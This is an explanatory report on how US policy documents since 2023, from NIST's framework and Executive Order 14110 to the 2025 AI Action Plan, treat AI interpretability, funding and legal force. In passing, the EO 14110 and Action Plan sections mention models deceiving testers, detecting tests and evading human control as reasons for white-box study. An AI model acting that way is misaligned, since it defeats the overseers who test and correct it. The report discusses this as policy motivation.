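# Interpretability in government AI policy documents since 2023

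## What interpretability means and how a policy document can commit a government

Interpretability is the study of how and why an AI system produces its outputs. This is hard because developers don't write the rules of a modern AI system by hand. They train a neural network, which consists of many connected arithmetic units, by adjusting millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs are good. The weights aren't labeled with what they do, so a developer can examine every one and still not know why the system gave a particular answer.

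Since 2023, the word "interpretability" has appeared in AI policy documents from the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, including action plans, budget memoranda, codes of practice, and the research agendas of AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models. Officials use the word to mean several things, and the documents range from binding law to nonbinding statements of aims. To understand what a government has committed to, a reader has to know what the word means in that document and what the document can require anyone to do.

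### One refused loan

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example of the letter an applicant might get after a bank's model refuses a loan, based on a record in the German Credit dataset. The model put the applicant's risk at 70%, above the cut-off of 25%. According to the letter, the main reason for the refusal was that the applicant wanted a 48-month loan, while approved applicants averaged about 18 months. The applicant's credit history had helped. The letter's advice was to ask for a shorter loan next time.

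A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote that letter from a table of SHAP values. SHAP takes the difference between a model's baseline prediction and its prediction for this person, and divides it among the inputs (loan length, credit history, amount borrowed). The paper's checks compare the letter only with the table, and on those checks it is fully faithful, with every value, sign and ranking correct. Neither the letter nor the table describes the steps the prediction model took to reach 70%.

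Now suppose the model is a neural network and a researcher looks inside it. She might find a group of units that estimates the applicant's age from the loan's length and the sum borrowed, and that this estimate raises the predicted risk. When she switches the group off, the refusal becomes an approval; when she switches off other groups, nothing changes. She has identified the internal computation that caused the refusal and tested her explanation by intervening. The letter was right that loan length mattered most, but it omitted that the model used loan length to estimate the applicant's age.

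The letter is an example of explainability, which means giving a person a usable account of an output or decision, whether or not anyone understands the system's inner workings. The researcher's account belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that studies a neural network's internal computations. Interpretability also includes models simple enough to understand from the start. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) presents one for credit decisions. The model sorts the inputs into meaningful groups, gives each group a subscore and combines the subscores into a final risk, so the reasons for a denial come directly from the calculation. The same paper gives the main objection to letters written after the fact, which is that they can differ from what the model computed and can contradict each other even when they describe the same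 model.

*Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) is a real example of the mechanistic kind, again from finance. It studies GPT-2 Small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. The researchers gave the model complaints from bank customers, such as one from a caller who says they were refused a payment plan because they were unemployed, and asked whether the complaint was an example of a fair-lending violation. They measured the answer as logit("Yes") − logit("No"), where a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word. They then used direct logit attribution to split that difference among the network's components, which is possible because this type of network adds its components' outputs together before it scores the next word. The result is a list of the components that push towards "Yes" and those that push towards "No".

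Methods also differ in the access they need. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods examine its internals. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses both on a language model that decides mortgage applications. The black-box half is a classic discrimination audit: the researchers vary whether the applicant has a typically Black name, then estimate the gap in approvals at each band of credit score, controlling for income, location, loan amount and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. The white-box half looks for the mechanism behind any bias, or behind its absence. As the title suggests, a model might pass the first test and fail the second. For governments the difference is a practical one. Anybody who can use a model can run black-box tests on it, but white-box work requires the weights, and a company that has not published them must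 agree, or be made, to hand them over. (Many writers also use "black box" more loosely, for any model that nobody can follow.)

### What American law asks of the bank

The United States has regulated loan refusals for decades, and its rules show how much explanation a government can demand without requiring interpretability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant." A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining it further. The lender may choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant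 scored furthest below the average.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to lenders whose AI models were "uninterpretable". A lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence. The bureau noted that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. But the duty was only to give true reasons, so a bank could meet it by going back to a simpler model, without anyone learning anything about neural networks.

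### NIST's two definitions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. It is a general guide for organisations that build or use AI, and NIST describes it as intended for voluntary use on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

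NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the relevant chapter of the framework, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". In NIST's shorter version, transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

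NIST uses "explainability" and "interpretability" in almost the opposite way from AI researchers. The researcher who switches units on and off is studying what NIST calls explainability. The letter telling the applicant what the result means and what to do next is closer to NIST's interpretability.

The definitions draw on psychology. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, argued that people form two mental pictures of a machine's output, an explanation and an interpretation. In the report's example of a car's "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic. Explanations help engineers debug a system, while interpretations help people make decisions. Broniatowski also collected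 definitions that do not fit this scheme. For the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, an interpretable model has a form that its designers constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects known facts about its subject, and an explainable model is a second model built afterwards to explain a black box. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present output in terms a human can understand, which merges the two ideas.

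NIST wants only modest steps on interpretability. It thinks organisations can often deal with the risk by telling people why a system made a particular prediction. Under the heading of explained and interpreted models, NIST's *Measure*, part of the companion playbook, suggests using decision trees and other readable models where possible, charting which inputs mattered, and testing explanations on the people who will receive them. It also suggests checking explanations for fidelity, because they may not summarise a complex system accurately. An organisation could take all these sensible steps without anyone studying the inside of a neural network, so the word "interpretable" in a government framework is no evidence that the government wants research on model internals.

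Public funding for the subject predates the framework. In 2021, Broniatowski listed the Explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, among the major government investments. Broniatowski credited the programme and the academic literature with trying to define design requirements that engineers could use to judge whether a system was interpretable or explainable.

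### Documents ranked by force

Policy documents also differ in how strongly they commit a government. The table lists the kinds of document from strongest to weakest, and its first four rows are modeled on American practice.

| Document | Whom it binds | What it can do about money | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Whoever it names, including private companies | Can appropriate funds | The legislature repeals or amends it |
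| Executive order | Federal agencies and, through them, contractors | Can steer funds that Congress has already provided | Any later president can revoke it |
| Budget memorandum | Agencies preparing their budget requests | Shapes the request; Congress decides | A later memorandum replaces it |
| Action plan | Nobody by itself; agencies act on it under powers they already have | None of its own | A new administration drops it |
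| Voluntary code | Those who sign | None | Signatories leave, or the issuer rewrites it |
| Research agenda | Nobody | Only what the issuing body can pay from its own budget | The issuing body changes its mind |

A valid executive order has the force of law, but later presidents are generally free to amend or repeal it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains. The service, which does research for Congress, gives an example. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked that one in January 2009.

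Guidance from a regulator is weaker still, because it can easily be withdrawn. The CFPB withdrew its circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's library entry, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03*. The Act and the official commentary, which requires accurate reasons, stayed in place.

A document can be voluntary even when a law requires someone to write it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to develop the risk framework, but following it is optional, as NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) makes clear. NIST is now revising the text, partly because the AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A code can also be more closely tied to the law than its name implies. For example, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is linked to the AI Act.

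### Where the money has to come from

Only Congress can provide federal money. The Constitution bars any payment from the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that makes funds available for a stated purpose. The president has no power to bypass this requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025). A presidential plan that calls for a billion dollars of interpretability research therefore gives agencies no additional money.

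An action plan can still redirect money that Congress has already appropriated. An appropriation sets an amount, a period and a purpose, and the agency often has a choice within those limits. For instance, Congress might provide a single sum for several grant programmes and let the agency decide how to divide it. If the law doesn't restrict that decision, the courts will not review it under the usual statute for challenging agency decisions. A science agency with a general research budget could therefore respond to an action plan by opening a funding competition for interpretability and paying for it from existing funds, which would leave less for other fields.

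Guidance from the White House budget office allows an agency to end a grant it has already awarded if the grant "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", and priorities change with administrations. Anyone who says a government "funded" interpretability ought to specify whether they mean a figure in a plan, an appropriation, an open competition or a signed grant.

### Four questions and three results

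Any policy text that mentions interpretability can be put to the same test.

1. Who must act, and how strong is the wording? "The agency shall" gives an instruction to somebody in particular. "Stakeholders should consider" does not.
2. Is there money, and can a reader trace it to a sum or an open competition?
3. Can an authority check whether the party has failed, and penalise it?
4. What has happened since?

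The answers lead to one of three results, which the following invented sentences illustrate.

"The Foundation shall award $20 million by open competition in fiscal year 2028 for research on the internal computations of neural networks." This is a funding commitment if Congress has appropriated the money. It identifies the sum, the payer and the work.

"Before release, a developer must give the regulator white-box test results for each model, on pain of a fine of up to 2% of annual revenue." This is an obligation: a duty on a named party that an authority can check and whose breach has a consequence. (American budget law uses the same word for a binding commitment to pay, which is a different matter.)

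The statement "The government should prioritise breakthroughs in AI interpretability" is an aspiration. It requires no one to act, comes with no money, and gives officials no way to establish that anyone has failed.

A document's legal rank does not predict which result it will produce. A research agenda binds nobody, but if the institute behind it has a grants budget, the agenda may lead to more funding for interpretability research than a statute that mentions interpretability in its preamble. Aspirations can also become firmer commitments when an agency later acts on them, which is the reason for the fourth question.

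Of the two American texts on explanation, NIST's framework is an aspiration, since it is voluntary and carries neither a grant nor a penalty. The lending rule is an obligation, because it names who must comply, requires a notice and makes lenders liable if they break it. But it only requires the bank to give an explanation, and a reason as brief as "length of residence" is enough.

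## United States executive policy from 2023 to January 2025

Between May 2023 and October 2024, the Biden administration produced five main texts on AI: a research plan, a set of promises from companies, an executive order, a memorandum on agencies' own use of AI, and a memorandum on national security. The research plan, the companies' promises and the national security memorandum named interpretability as a research subject but did not require or fund work on it. The executive order and the memorandum on agencies' use were binding, and they required tests, reports and notices. The traceable funding for interpretability came from a National Science Foundation programme that opened before any of the five texts appeared.

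### The research plan of May 2023

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) sets out the research problems on which federal agencies should focus their AI spending. The council, which coordinates science across government for the White House, issued earlier versions in 2016 and 2019. The body of the plan uses "interpretability" or "interpretable" ten times and "explainability" or "explainable" six times. The table gives the main passages, including one on the same subject that uses none of these words.

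| Chapter | Wording | What the passage concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research: data | Data's role in "creating interpretable, reproducible algorithms" | Building models that people can read |
| Fundamental research: general-purpose systems | "techniques for explaining and interpreting model outputs" | The outputs of large models such as GPT-4 |
| Ethics | Users who can "make sense of system behavior in context" | Explanations for the people who use a system |
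| Safety | How much testing is enough for "not fully explainable systems" | Testing before release |
| Security | "trade-offs between interpretability and accuracy" | An open research question |
| Standards | Agreed definitions, standards and metrics | Vocabulary and measurement |

The ethics chapter covers the subject most fully. It describes the explainability of deep learning models as a difficult technical problem, but says that solving it is not enough because users must also be able to make sense of what the system does, which the chapter calls interpretability. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well others understand them, so the chapter concludes that interpretability "will require fundamental research into communications".

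This is close to how NIST uses the term, and it affects who could claim to be doing what the plan calls for. A project that tested whether rejected loan applicants understood their refusal letters would fit the chapter's idea of interpretability better than one that studied the internals of the lender's model.

The passages closest to mechanistic interpretability contain neither word. One calls for theoretical research on how some AI techniques, "especially generative AI", work. Another suggests that understanding how deep networks build their internal representations could let researchers design networks that handle uncertainty better and need less training data. The safety chapter also calls for researchers outside the richest organisations to be able to analyse very large models. A keyword search misses all of these passages and returns several hits that have nothing to do with model internals.

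The plan's commitment to interpretability is weak. It typically uses phrases such as "is needed" and "are important". It assigns no interpretability task to a particular agency and sets no deadline or funding for one. The proposed measures of progress include total investment in AI research, the number of scholarships, and the number of people using a planned national computing resource. Agencies could spend nothing on interpretability for three years, until the next progress report was due, and still score well on all of these measures.

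### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, had already opened a competition by the time the plan appeared. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, announced in early 2023, offered $20 million for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. Part of the money came from the NSF's private partners, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a long interest in AI risk, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

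The call for proposals asked mainly for systems that researchers could show to be safe, by proof or by rigorous testing. It also invited work on reverse-engineering trained models and interpreting their internal logic to find behaviour that black-box testing would miss. This work is mechanistic interpretability, although the call did not use the term, and the request for it is more direct than anything in the research plan.

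In October 2023 the NSF announced a first round of awards worth $10.9 million. Researchers in formal verification, robotics and safe control competed for the same grants, so neither that figure nor the $20 million is a budget for interpretability alone. The programme still counts as a funding commitment because it had a known sum, an open competition, and a call under which interpretability researchers could apply. It did not result from the research plan, which came out later.

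### The companies' promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. Under the commitment on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, they promised to advance AI safety research, including research on the interpretability of AI systems' decision-making processes. This wording is closer to researchers' usage than that of the federal plan's ethics chapter because it concerns how a system reaches its decisions, and the commitment includes no promise to the people those decisions affect.

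The promise includes no minimum amount of research, no deadline and no provision for inspection. A company could claim to have kept it whether it published one interpretability paper a year or fifty. Several of the signatories already employed interpretability researchers, so it is hard to attribute their later work to the promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and in theory a broken public promise might count as deception, but it is difficult to see what evidence would prove a breach of this one.

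The White House treated the commitments as a model for other countries. In Executive Order 14110, issued three months later, it directed the secretary of state to encourage allies to support similar ones.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on 30 October 2023. The order, which fills about 35 pages of the Federal Register, was the administration's strongest instrument on AI. It gave named officials dozens of instructions, most with deadlines, but does not contain the words "interpretability" or "explainability".

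The order's first principle says that making AI safe means dealing with security risks "while navigating AI's opacity and complexity". The order proposes evaluating systems before and after release, but it does not call for making them less opaque.

The order's one large demand on private companies shows the same preference. The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require reports from developers of the most powerful models under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Until the secretary set another threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in red-team tests.

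The government therefore asked about the weights only as something that could be stolen. Red-teamers can rely on black-box methods alone, so a developer could meet the reporting requirement without examining the model's internal computations. This is a little odd, because the order lists evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" among the abilities that make a model risky. The possibility that a model might deceive its testers is the standard argument for white-box methods, since a deceptive model would also behave well in tests.

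Two other passages in the order come closer to addressing explanation. The first, on public benefits, gave the secretary of agriculture, whose department runs the food stamp programme, 180 days to issue guidance to the state, local, tribal and territorial offices that administer its benefits. The guidance had to ensure that programmes using automated systems would allow auditing of "the logic used to arrive at an individual decision", so that officials could judge appeals.

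Under this standard, if a state's system cuts off a family's food assistance and the family appeals, an auditor should be able to reconstruct why. That is easy if the system applies written rules or adds up a points score, but if it uses a neural network, a letter explaining the decision after the fact might not be enough. This clause is the most demanding in the order in substance, though it reaches the benefit offices only through guidance. The parallel instruction to the secretary of health and human services covers notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer, but not auditing of the decision logic.

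The second passage addresses independent regulators, such as the CFPB. The order's definition of an agency excludes them, so the order could only "encourage" them to consider using their powers. One suggestion was that they emphasise or clarify what they expect of companies' "ability to explain their use of AI models". The CFPB had done this for lenders a year earlier. The passage sets no deadline, and it is easier for a company to explain how it uses a model than to explain the model itself.

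#### Where the order put research money

The order took several steps to promote privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods for using data without exposing the people in it, that it did not take for interpretability. It defined the technologies, directed the NSF to fund a research network for them within 120 days and to prioritise research that would help agencies adopt them, and gave NIST a year to write guidelines on one of them.

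Interpretability researchers could still benefit indirectly from the order. It gave the NSF 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which provides researchers with computing power, data and models, and 540 days to establish at least four National AI Research Institutes in addition to the existing 25. Interpretability researchers could apply for the computing time like other researchers. Both programs depended on the money Congress had appropriated.

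The order also directed the secretary of commerce to report within 270 days on powerful models whose weights are publicly available, weighing the security risks against benefits such as AI safety research. This mattered for interpretability because the public availability of weights affected how many models academics could study with white-box methods.

### What M-24-10 asked of agencies

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 150 days to write rules for the government's own use of AI, and directed it to draw on an earlier White House document, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. One of the Blueprint's five protections is "Notice and Explanation". The order's list of practices to borrow includes notice that an agency is using AI and human review of adverse decisions, but not explanation.

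Shalanda Young, the office's director, issued the rules as memorandum M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, the day they were due. The memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to any AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The practices did not apply to the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum did not cover AI in national security systems.

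Before using a system it has bought to score benefit claims, for example, an agency must write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, and have someone who played no part in its development review the paperwork. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency "must use alternative test methodologies", such as sending queries and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. Young made black-box testing an accepted way to comply. The rule is sensible for an office that wants agencies to test what they buy, but it removes a reason for the vendor to open the model to inspection.

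White-box methods would have helped with the memorandum's provision on proxies. Agencies "should also assess and document" whether a model could foreseeably use other attributes as stand-ins for a protected characteristic such as race or age. The imaginary lending model that inferred an applicant's age from the length of the loan is an example. An agency can look for this risk in the data alone, by checking whether loan length correlates with age. To learn whether the model uses the correlation, the agency would have to run careful experiments on the inputs or examine the model's internals. Young asks agencies to assess only what is foreseeable, and uses "should" where the neighbouring duties use "must".

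Several duties did concern people's understanding of AI:

- Agencies had to train the staff who operate a system to "interpret and act on the AI's output", and to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.
- They had to publish a plain-language description of what each covered system does, and give reasonable notice to people who deal with a service that relies on it and whom it is likely to affect.
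- For AI that affects rights, they had to tell people about adverse decisions and honour any duty to explain them that other law already imposed.

These duties concern explanation in the broad sense, and none requires knowing how the model computes its answer. The plain-language description covers the system as a whole, so a claimant could read it and still not know why the agency refused her claim.

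A less noticed provision did more for research on model internals. It required agencies to share the custom-built models they were actively using and release them as open source, including the weights, unless a legal restriction, a contract or a risk to security, privacy or the agency's work prevented it. Outside researchers could then apply white-box methods to released models that the government was using on the public. The exceptions were broad, though, and the requirement did not cover commercial models that agencies bought.

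M-24-10 was binding. Agencies had to document their compliance for the budget office, certify their exemptions every year and switch off systems that did not comply. They also had to publish compliance plans within 180 days. Some of these plans are still available, including the Small Business Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024). But an agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice by finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, and the budget office could allow a delay of up to a year. The memorandum gave the public no right to enforce it. It also provided no new money, so agency heads were to reprioritise existing funds or ask for more through the usual budget process.

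### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

Executive Order 14110 had also called for a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The memorandum directs several defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies to prioritise research on AI safety and trustworthiness, as appropriate, and to find partners in industry and universities. The topics it lists that this research may cover include interpretability, formal methods (mathematical proofs about how software behaves) and privacy-enhancing technologies.

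Under the passage, agencies "shall" prioritise safety research, and that research "may" include interpretability. An agency could therefore comply by spending its whole safety budget on formal methods. The passage sets no deadline or funding amount, so for interpretability it is an aspiration, although one addressed to agencies with very large research budgets. It concerns research and creates no obligations to people affected by a decision.

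### What survived January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 (US Code note, reproduced by CounselStack). This removed the legal basis for the reporting rules and the instruction on auditing benefit decisions. In a second order, signed three days later, he directed his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and called for a new AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

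The revocation had little effect on interpretability research, since the order had never mentioned interpretability. It mattered more for explanation because it removed the audit clause. That clause gave appeals officers no rights, but it was the order's only request for the logic behind an individual decision.

The budget office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, now lists the old memorandum as defunct in its entry *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. M-25-21 kept many of its requirements despite the change of president. Agencies still have chief AI officers and public inventories of their AI systems. They must still test important systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must also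 still stop using any system that does not comply, unless they have a waiver.

M-25-21 merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies a year to apply the new practices. It dropped the requirement to assess and mitigate algorithmic discrimination, including the passage on proxies. Plain-language notice is no longer a separate minimum practice. M-25-21 is binding, like the memorandum it replaced, but contains less about what the public can find out.

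The remaining documents did not depend on the order in the same way. The National Security Memorandum fell within the review because the order had called for it, but Biden had signed it separately, and revoking the order did not cancel it. The companies had made their promises voluntarily, so a president could not revoke them. The NSF's safety programme predated the order and was funded by the agency's own budget and its partners.

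AGORA lists the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) as enacted and does not mark it defunct, but this is weak evidence that anyone still follows it. In April 2025 the White House science office asked the public for ideas for a new plan. The 2023 plan has no deadlines, assigned tasks or money for interpretability, so it can lapse without anyone withdrawing it.

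## The 2025 AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which President Trump had ordered in January. Most of it is about winning the race for dominance in AI by cutting regulation, building data centres and selling American technology abroad. But a short section on its ninth page, "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", calls for interpretability research more directly than any of the Biden administration's five texts did.

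The section contains one paragraph of reasoning and three recommendations from the White House: a research programme led by DARPA, priority for interpretability in the next federal plan for AI research, and a hackathon at which academics would test AI systems. It sets no budget or deadline for any of them and places no duty on AI companies. By late 2026 DARPA had announced a programme, but there was no public sign of the research plan or the hackathon.

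### A military reason for looking inside

The AI Action Plan states that developers understand large language models in general terms but often cannot explain why one produced a particular output. This makes the models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence, national security and other work where lives are at stake. The plan argues that the United States could use AI more fully in those fields if researchers made fundamental breakthroughs.

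This argument treats interpretability as a way to get AI adopted. It doesn't mention people affected by AI decisions, such as the families whose benefit appeals concerned the Biden administration. The section also doesn't define interpretability, although its opening complaint about the "inner workings" of AI systems is closer to researchers' usage than to NIST's. Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, described the plan as calling for investment in *mechanistic* interpretability. That is a natural reading, but the section never uses the narrower term, and a project that explained outputs without studying a model's internals could also qualify.

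*Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing briefing by staff of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, gives its own short definitions of interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, control as keeping them under human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China.

The weakest step in the White House's argument is the link it draws between explaining a system's behavior and predicting it. Engineers can often predict what a system will do without being able to explain why, if they test it enough under realistic conditions. The plan's next section proposes this kind of testing, with guidelines for agencies, places to try out AI systems safely, and meetings at least twice a year to share methods. If testing lets engineers predict a model's behavior well enough for military use, the case for studying its internals is weaker.

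Dean Ball, the White House adviser who drafted most of the plan, spoke to Labenz soon after leaving government in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. He said that OpenAI's o3 model could identify him as someone who had worked on AI policy at the White House. He wanted to know whether this changed its answers to his questions about AI policy, and he did not think anyone understood the effect well.

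Suppose the user is an intelligence analyst asking about a foreign army. Testers could ask the same question under several false identities and compare the answers, but a model that can identify its user from small cues might also detect a test. A researcher with access to the model's internals could look for its representation of who is asking, change it, and see whether the answer changes too. This would be more direct evidence, if the researcher could find that representation.

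Ball gave the example of a language model that only summarises intelligence. He argued that it could matter a great deal, because moving and analysing information quickly has often decided wars. Labenz was more worried about combat, and said he would want any problem of models deceiving their users solved before he went into battle alongside a model. Ball expected DARPA to make a "quite significant investment" in these problems.

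### What the White House recommended

The recommendation to DARPA is the firmest of the three. Under it, DARPA would launch and lead a "technology development program" with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office at NIST that tests advanced AI models. An outsider can check whether such a programme exists. But the programme would cover AI control and adversarial robustness as well as interpretability, and the White House did not suggest how to divide the effort. DARPA could spend nine-tenths of the budget on robustness and still follow the recommendation.

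The Action Plan next recommends prioritising "fundamental advancements" in the same three fields in the forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan, the successor to the 2023 research plan. Elsewhere, it puts the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in charge of writing the strategic plan. The 2023 plan assigned no tasks or money, and unless the new one does, making interpretability a priority in it would only add more guidance. Interpretability would also compete with research that advances AI's capabilities, which the Action Plan separately tells OSTP to prioritise.

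The hackathon has the least to do with interpretability. The departments of defence, energy and homeland security, CAISI, the NSF and academic partners "should coordinate" it, with no agency in charge. Talented people from American universities would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities, and could do most of this testing with black-box methods. Breaking Defense, a military news site, described the hackathons as essentially open invitations to outsiders.

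The plan recommends these actions rather than ordering them. "Launch" and "prioritize" appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and the introduction describes the plan's aim as setting out policy recommendations. In another interview, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball called the plan "more of a report" than an executive order and said that it contained no "shalls". He had looked for actions that agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets, which meant that DARPA and the NSF would have to pay for any new interpretability work out of existing funds.

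The White House used stronger language on other subjects than on interpretability. It recommended that agencies "mandate" access to language models for employees whose work could benefit, and "require" federally funded researchers to disclose certain datasets. On the same day as the plan, it also released three executive orders instructing officials on ideological neutrality in the AI that agencies buy, exports of American AI, and permits for data centres, but none on interpretability.

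The plan requires even less of companies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the policy database's entry for the document, classifies it as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. The interpretability section does not require developers to study their own models, publish their findings, or let anyone else study the models. In the section on open models, the White House acknowledged that academic research often depends on access to a model's weights, but it let developers decide whether to release them. A university team with DARPA funding would still need the developer's permission to examine the internals of a closed model.

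When it was published, the section was an aspiration, but a fairly promising one because it named a lead agency with a large research budget.

### Where the passage came from

The government asked the public for ideas before it wrote the plan. The consultation ran from 6 February to 15 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The public submitted more than 10,000 comments, and at least one group of researchers asked for something close to what the White House later recommended.

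*AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) made its case in the administration's own terms. It argued that the leading drug companies rely on an understanding of genes and chemistry, rather than breeding organisms or guessing at medicines blindly, and that the companies that understand what happens inside AI systems will lead in the same way. As evidence that this is possible, it cited researchers who extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters.

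They also warned that American secrecy was helping China. Researchers who wanted to know how "reasoning" models work were studying DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with public weights, because OpenAI gave them no access to the internals of its own. The submission made three requests:

- Sustained funding for interpretability research, with DARPA, the NSF and the Department of Energy among the suggested sources.
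- A working group at NIST on standards for AI interpretability and control.
- Computing power set aside for interpretability research by the NSF and the departments of energy and defence.

The funding would support projects such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau directs. It runs researchers' code inside the same secure system as a model, so they can inspect and alter the model's calculations but cannot copy its weights. The authors had an interest in the outcome, since they all work in the field and McGrath co-founded a company that sells interpretability tools. Still, their proposal addressed how outsiders can study a closed model, which the Action Plan did not.

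The submission and the plan both pair interpretability with control, name DARPA and the NSF, and promise American dominance. But the plan's interpretability section omits a standards group, reserved computing power and a scheme for access to closed models, the proposal that Bau and colleagues had argued for at greatest length. The White House added robustness and the hackathon, and it justified the research by military need, whereas Bau and colleagues had written mostly about science and industry.

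No public record shows that the drafters used this submission. The lack of credit is weak evidence that they did not, because the submission gave the government permission to reuse its text without attribution. House committee staff described the plan as incorporating feedback from the comments but did not connect any comment to this section. Ball told Statecraft that many comments were very helpful, and gave advice on power for data centres as an example. He also said he had done most of his research for the plan before joining the White House.

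The dates fit that account. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Ball arrived in mid-April, which was about a month after the consultation closed. He recalled that the draft was about 75% of the way to its final form by late April. But OSTP had been responsible for the plan since January, so a colleague might have read the submission before Ball arrived.

Ball's influence on the section is the best documented. He wrote most of the text, had the final say when agencies disagreed about the wording, and thought the military needed interpretability. He sent each agency the recommendations that concerned it, along with the others under the same heading, and negotiated the wording over roughly two and a half months. If he followed this procedure here, the defence and commerce departments and the NSF all agreed to the section before it was published.

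Nine months before the plan, Biden's National Security Memorandum had listed interpretability among the safety topics that defence and intelligence agencies could study. It is therefore safer to treat the submission as a sign that the idea was already popular than as the source of the passage.

### Who liked it and who wanted more

People worried about AI risk had expected very little from the plan. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer from that week, described widespread relief and listed the interpretability section first among the parts that had drawn the most praise. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the whole plan "cautiously promising". In its commentary, the group welcomed the DARPA-led research and described the opacity of AI systems as a serious national security risk.

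Transformer's writer was less sure that anything would come of it, saying that nobody knew how much the government would invest in interpretability and that the promise might turn out to be "little more than lip service". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group, liked the attention to interpretability but thought the plan would stay aspirational without money, staff and timelines.

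Other critics wanted the government to do more than fund research. Although the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a free-market think tank and the plan was deregulatory, AEI's article *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published five days after the plan, put interpretability and model behaviour first among the "high-stakes gaps" where federal agencies might need to be more active. The plan has a section on the subject, so it is an exaggeration to say that the White House overlooked it. The complaint makes more sense as a judgement that three recommendations were not enough.

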